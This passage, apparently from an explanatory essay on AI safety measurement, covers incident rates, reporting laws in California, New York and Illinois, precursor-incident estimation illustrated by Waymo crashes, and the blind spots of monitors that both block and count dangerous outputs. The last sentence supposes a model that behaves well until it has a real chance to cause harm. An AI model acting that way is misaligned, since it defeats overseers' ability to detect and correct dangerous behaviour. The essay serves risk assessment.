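Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. This number has no denominator either. If there were 30,000 incidents in a year of queries in the running example, the rate would be about 3 in 100 million. If they came instead from a collection the size of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for break-ins, the rate would be 6 in 100,000, more than 2,000 times higher.

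Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem. Abraham and colleagues explain that reports can rise because a system has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. To estimate exposure to deepfake software, they had to use the number of people who had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. They think experts can use such data to judge whether a harm is rare, spreading or established, but not to calculate an exact risk.

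### What the reporting laws would add

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

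These laws should produce more consistent counts of serious incidents. None of them appears to require developers to report how many queries or agent-hours the incidents came from, so the counts alone won't yield rates. IIHS found the same gap in the rules for driverless cars. Requiring developers to report usage alongside incidents would close most of it. California's deadline also starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring would file fewer reports and look safer.

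### Failures that must not happen even once

Measurement after release works well for failures that recur and can be repaired. The developer sees a few, estimates the rate, fixes the cause and checks whether the rate falls. This approach doesn't work for catastrophic failures, because the first one already causes the harm that the budget was meant to prevent.

A long accident-free record doesn't help enough either. If a service runs for T years at a constant level of use without an accident, the upper bound is 3/T accidents a year, however many queries it handles. Ten years without an accident would give a bound of 0.3 a year, 30 times the running example's limit of one a century. Strigini also raises the ethics of transferring risk between current and future users. With staged release, the first users bear a risk so that later ones can know how large it is. That may be fair when the worst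 outcome is a bad answer, but it is much harder to defend when the outcome could be 50 deaths.

### Minor incidents as warning signs

A developer who can't wait for accidents can count the smaller incidents that might have led to one. The calculation is

accident rate = rate of minor incidents × chance that one becomes an accident

In the running example, other barriers stop 99 of every 100 dangerous outputs from causing an accident. A year without an accident supports an upper bound of three accidents a year. If the developer would detect every dangerous output, a year without any supports an upper bound of three dangerous outputs a year, and therefore 0.03 accidents a year, which is 100 times lower.

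Using minor incidents to estimate the risk of severe ones works best when both have the same cause and chance determines which occurs. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways took a wrong route onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles drove around it safely. The next one hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain, but they could easily have died. The following March, another Waymo stopped on a highway on-ramp in Miami for 45 minutes while cars swerved around it. Nobody was hurt, but it was evidence about the risk of a fatal crash.

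The method fails when minor and severe incidents have different causes. For human drivers in Waymo's data, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. A likely reason is that front-to-rear collisions, which people usually survive without serious injury, made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of human drivers'. The estimate therefore made Waymo look more dangerous than it was. The same method could make a language model look safer than it is if its developer trained away the common minor failures but not the causes of the severe ones.

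The monitor that blocks dangerous outputs may also be the developer's only way of counting them. If it blocks 99 outputs in a year, the developer knows about those 99 but not about any the monitor missed, which are the ones that could cause an accident. A second detector that works differently, or a later review of a random sample of actions, can reveal some of the missed outputs.

Some severe failures may have no minor version. A fault with a single rare trigger would give no warning, and neither would a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to cause harm.
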